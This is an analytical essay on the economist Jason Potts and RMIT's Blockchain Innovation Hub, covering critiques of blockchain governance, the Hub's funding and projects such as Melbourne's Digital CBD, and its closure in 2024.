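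The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, was an early test. It raised up to $250 million from thousands of people, but in June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in its code to take about $60 million. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was not theft, because the code permitted it and the code was the contract. Ethereum's developers then released new software that reversed the transfers. Arruñada took this to show that smart contracts may still need someone to enforce them. Davidson and colleagues cite The DAO as an example of how blockchains can remove the middleman from venture capital. They describe it in the present tense and don't mention the theft or the reversal.

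They do partly defend blockchain government, on the grounds that users who dislike a decision can copy the code and leave. Some Ethereum users did this and kept the original ledger going as Ethereum Classic. That works for coins, which then exist on both ledgers. But a container of coffee can't be in two places, so if the ledger that tracks it splits, somebody outside has to decide which version counts.

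*The blockchain paradox* (Lehdonvirta, 2016) makes a more general argument about governance. Somebody has to make a ledger's rules and change them when they fail, and if users must trust those people anyway, the same people could run an ordinary database. This weakens the case for a blockchain most where a trustworthy record-keeper already exists. Companies in several countries that distrust one another's governments may still prefer rules that no single party can change alone.

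Arruñada's main concern was property, because ownership has to hold against everyone and not only the people who agree to a contract. A ledger may record that A has sold a house to B, but a bank with a mortgage on the house took no part in that agreement, and a public authority has to settle whose claim comes first. Under a Swedish proposal to use a blockchain for house sales, the land registry would keep its power to check and approve each change of owner, at least at first. *The Limits of Smart Contracts* (2019) makes the related argument that contract law remains relevant to promises to do something outside the blockchain.

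Davidson and colleagues answered part of this by arguing that people can automate only the terms they are able to specify. That is plausible for a payment due on a fixed date. But it leaves the difficult cases to firms and courts, so it is hard to see how blockchains could destroy the corporate economy.

Early experience in supply chains also supported the sceptics. Roeck, Sternberg and Hofmann (2019), in *Distributed ledger technology in supply chains*, reported that companies and other organisations abandoned the vast majority of distributed ledger projects after a short period. A reviewer of *Understanding the Blockchain Economy* for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank in California, acknowledged that large commercial uses were "nearly unknown". Berg, Davidson and Potts had compared blockchains with the joint-stock corporation, which came to dominate big business within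 a century. The reviewer wrote that, on that analogy, no form of organisation other than the blockchain would be viable within a few years, but in 2026 corporations still run most large businesses.

### The turn to AI

George Washington University's *Professor Jason Potts* also lists the economics of AI among his subjects. Berg, Davidson and Potts applied their theory to AI in *Institutions to constrain chaotic robots*. According to Future Campus' *Blockchain offers opportunity to contain 'chaotic robots'*, they considered language models too unpredictable to trust with even modest tasks such as email. They proposed that users bind the models with smart contracts that state what the models may and may not do, and preferred this to a regulator, who would have discretion.

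Consumers have since begun to delegate such tasks to AI agents, which by December 2026 could send email and make purchases through users' accounts. A smart contract could limit how much an agent spends, but it could not filter out foolish emails, because whether an email is foolish depends on facts that no ledger records.

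## The RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub, 2017 to 2024, and after

Potts worked at RMIT for at least two years before it had a blockchain centre. In RMIT University's list of his honours, the last from the University of Queensland is a 2009 teaching award, and the first from RMIT are two 2015 research awards. According to an early World Economic Forum biography, he was already a professor of economics at RMIT, and still an adjunct at Queensland, when his research centred on the innovation commons. By December 2021 his title was Distinguished Professor.

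He also held positions outside the university. The International Joseph A. Schumpeter Society, which had given him its prize, made him a vice-president in 2016. He is an editor of the *Journal of Institutional Economics*, which published the main statement of institutional cryptoeconomics in 2018. He sat on the board of the Australian Digital Commerce Association, a blockchain industry body, and became a fellow of the British Blockchain Association, whose journal published *The Cost of Trust*.

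### Aims, staff and money

On 6 September 2017, RMIT announced the Hub, led by Potts and based in its School of Economics, Finance and Marketing. *World's first research centre on social science of blockchain* (Glanz, 2017) set out four aims. The Hub would build a research team on the economic, cultural and social effects of blockchains. It would work with companies, including by preparing students for jobs and giving business advice. It would also measure the size and impact of the blockchain economy, and take part in government policy and public debate.

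The claim to be first depends on the words "social science", since computer scientists at other universities already studied blockchains. The aims also competed for the same few people's time. An article in an economics journal can take years to write and publish, while a company usually wants advice within weeks.

Chris Berg became co-director and Darcy Allen deputy director. The Hub closely mixed research with business. Allen, for example, describes himself in RMIT's *Darcy Allen* as a researcher and writer who helps design business models for "web3", its supporters' name for online services built on blockchains.

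In February 2020 RMIT announced that it was investing $6 million in the Hub. According to iTnews' *RMIT's Blockchain Innovation Hub gets a $6m boost*, the money came on top of earlier funding and was largely for a new Blockchain Business Lab, which would bring together staff from business, law, economics and sociology. Potts's university profile lists RMIT's grant to the Hub as $5.95 million, probably the same sum before rounding.

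The grants with stated amounts on Potts's profile total about $42.1 million, but $32.6 million of that belongs to the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a national centre that RMIT administers. The centre has funding from 2020 to 2027, and Potts is one of its many chief investigators. The profile total is more than five times the Hub's own funding, which came to just under $8 million from an RMIT grant and a later $2 million from the state of Victoria.

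### Teaching, rankings and advice to government

The Hub's teaching began in 2018, when RMIT launched what it called Australia's first university short course on blockchain strategy. RMIT later arranged joint teaching and research with the Singapore Institute of Management and its own campus in Vietnam. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, counted seven blockchain courses at RMIT and named IBM, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Deloitte and EY among the Hub's partners.

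CoinDesk also ranked RMIT second in its region for blockchain. In June 2019 Kaiko, which sells data on cryptocurrency markets, had ranked the university third in the world for the study of digital currencies, in a list of ten that RMIT publicised. Both companies depend on the industry the Hub studied. Their rankings are good evidence that people in that industry knew of the Hub, but much weaker evidence about the quality of its research.

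Of Potts's publications, *The Cost of Trust* comes closest to measuring the blockchain economy, and it was only a pilot study. When RMIT announced the $6 million, more than two years after the Hub opened, the university was still relying on outside figures for the economy's size. It cited a forecast by Gartner, a research and consulting firm, that blockchain would generate over US$3 trillion of business value a year by 2030.

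Potts had more success reaching government. He served on the steering committee of the National Blockchain Roadmap, the federal government's plan for the technology, and RMIT described the Hub's contribution to the plan as significant. He also worked on several state projects, including a 2018 study of a blockchain for the Victorian Water Register, which records who holds rights to the state's water, and a 2019 framework for judging the risks and opportunities of blockchain schemes in Victoria. The water register is a good test of his theory because it is a ledger that a government keeps and buyers and sellers have to trust. Arruñada's objection about property also applies to water rights.

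The Roadmap called for common standards and a framework for building recognised qualifications. RMIT then paid for a laboratory to work on both. The Hub helped to shape the Roadmap, so the Roadmap's enthusiasm for blockchain is not independent support for the Hub's views. Governments often have to take advice from people with a stake in the answer, because few others know the subject.

### The Digital CBD project

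The Hub's largest public project concerned Melbourne's central business district (CBD), which had emptied during long pandemic lockdowns. Victoria gave the project $2 million through a fund that supported universities after the pandemic. The Victorian Government's *Victorian Higher Education State Investment Fund* does not list the project separately, so the money may have been part of a larger grant, such as the $6.68 million that RMIT received for "Digital and Business Transformation". The $2 million is easy to confuse with the $2.16 million that the same fund gave separately to the Centre of Excellence for research equipment (Walsh 2021, *ADM+S Receives $2.16million Investment from Victorian Government*).

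The Hub shared the work with RMIT's centres for cyber security and digital ethnography. RMIT's *The Future of the Digital CBD* lists five reports and a final roadmap. The reports cover the general opportunity, city precincts, supply chains, digital skills and infrastructure.

Potts co-wrote the opening report, published on 1 December 2021. He argued that the pandemic and the rapid spread of digital tools were "twin shocks" that would permanently restructure the economy, although the foundations had been building for two decades. RMIT's *The future of a Digital CBD* gives the example of a café on the ground floor of an office tower. If live data showed the owner how many people would be in the building that day, the café could order the right amount of food and call in the right number of staff.

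The Hub itself proposed a blockchain-based decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) for Docklands, a waterfront district beside the CBD. A DAO is a group that keeps its rules and shared funds in smart contracts and lets its members vote on changes. Max Parasol, the Hub researcher who wrote the report, wanted a pilot that would collect local data for small and medium-sized businesses. RMIT supported the idea with figures showing that DAOs had grown from 13,000 users to more than 1.6 million during 2021. Those figures were worldwide and did not measure whether shopkeepers in Docklands would join a DAO. The scheme remained a proposal in the material that RMIT published.

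The café example also shows how little of this needs a blockchain. The tower's manager already knows how many passes opened the doors each day and could send the café that number the next morning. Lehdonvirta's argument about ordinary databases applies here. A DAO would help only if the landlords and shopkeepers could not agree on anyone, including the city council, to hold the data.

For the final report, researchers surveyed 2,064 people across Melbourne, its suburbs and Victoria's regional centres in April 2022, soon after the city reopened. Maddox and Flore (2022) describe the sample as representative in *The 'city' is becoming increasingly digital, forcing us to rethink its role*. On average, people came into the city about once a month. One in seven employed people worked entirely from home, and a third split their time between home and a workplace. RMIT's *How Melburnians work, learn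 and thrive in a post-lockdown city* reports that only 12.5 per cent of Melbourne residents worked full-time in the CBD in a typical week, and that 78.2 per cent considered having a choice of where to work at least moderately important.

Maddox and Flore concluded that Melbourne was no longer mainly a place where workers go. They relied partly on an average of nine hours a week spent in the city for work, which they describe both as the average for people who went in to work and as the average for everyone in the workforce. RMIT reported that 45.9 per cent of respondents had their main workplace in the CBD. If that share applies to the workforce, and the nine hours are an average over all workers, then those based in the CBD spent nearly 20 hours a week there, about half of a full-time job.

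The survey is also weak evidence of change because it had no earlier round for comparison. Respondents thought they spent about as much time in the city as before the pandemic, yet a quarter of those in Melbourne said they spent much less. Maddox fairly called the results a baseline for measuring later changes. A second survey with the same questions a year or two later would have shown whether the habits of April 2022 lasted.

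Three research centres that the state had paid for advice made ten recommendations in the final roadmap, to be carried out over five years. The leading one was a new Digital Cities Research Centre, which would be the first in the world, according to RMIT's *Melbourne's future relies on quality digital infrastructure and skills*. The others included a digital skills academy, sustainable data centres, a trial of virtual supply chains, DAOs for managing data and a programme to attract migrants. Berg argued in iTnews' *RMIT University recommends world-first Melbourne Digital Cities Research Centre* that people already lived in a "metaverse", an immersive digital world with real commerce, so nobody needed to build one.

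### Closure

Most public information about the end of the Hub comes from Cointelegraph, another cryptocurrency news site. On 22 November 2024 Ellie Rennie, an RMIT researcher who had written with Potts on blockchains and the creative industries, said the university had shut the Hub down. Potts said talks were continuing. On 12 December RMIT confirmed that from 2025 the Hub would be a research group within its finance school and that its staff would return to teaching. Potts told staff that the Hub would shut on 23 December.

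The change could therefore accurately be called a reorganisation by RMIT or a closure by people who worked at the Hub. But researchers who have gone back to teaching have much less time for research than those at a dedicated centre.

Cointelegraph's sources disagreed about the cause. Some, speaking anonymously, blamed weak research output and funding. Others said the university had asked the Hub to work at the speed of industry and outside normal academic practice.

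The complaint about output is hard to reconcile with the Hub's early years. Potts's profile lists at least a dozen publications on blockchains from 2018 to 2021, including a book and an article in *Research Policy*, a leading journal on innovation. But the list stops in 2021 and covers only one member of staff, so the Hub may have published less in the years before it closed. The complaint about funding is better supported. The largest sum that went to the Hub itself came from RMIT, and the state's project finished in 2022. Potts and his colleagues won outside money for particular studies, such as $413,000 from the ARC for work on cryptocurrencies and public finance, but a grant of that size pays for a few researchers for a few years.

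The explanation about industry speed fits the 2017 aims, which included business advice, and the 2020 Business Lab. It is also consistent with the complaint about output, because staff who advise companies and run short courses have less time to write the articles and grant applications by which universities usually judge them. If that is what happened, RMIT closed the Hub partly because of the advisory work it had set the Hub up to do.

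A general shortage of money at the university is a less convincing explanation. RMIT's *Statement* for its 2024 annual report records a return to operating surplus, ahead of expectations, with revenue growing from both international and domestic students. An unexpected surplus would not, however, have reassured managers while they were planning the next year's budget. Growing student numbers may also have made the Hub's staff more useful as teachers.

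### Potts's position since 2025

Potts kept his professorship. An EconPapers record updated in February 2026 lists his workplace as RMIT's School of Economics, Finance and Marketing, where he was a professor when the Hub began. George Washington University's biography of him omits the Hub. Other, out-of-date biographies still include it. His RMIT profile and his Centre of Excellence page list him as the Hub's co-director, and the Creative PEC, a British research centre on the creative industries, lists him as a professor at the Hub.

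The Hub's worth is hard to judge from these records. The $6 million shows how much RMIT expected of the Hub in 2020, and university announcements describe projects at their launch, before their results are known. Reports of the closure depend on people with a stake in it. Better evidence would come from the people the Hub was meant to serve, such as the officials who run the water register or the students who took the short course. If Potts, Berg and Allen publish as much on blockchains from ordinary academic posts after the closure as they did at the Hub, then a separate centre added little to their research, and the case for it would have to rest on its teaching and advice.
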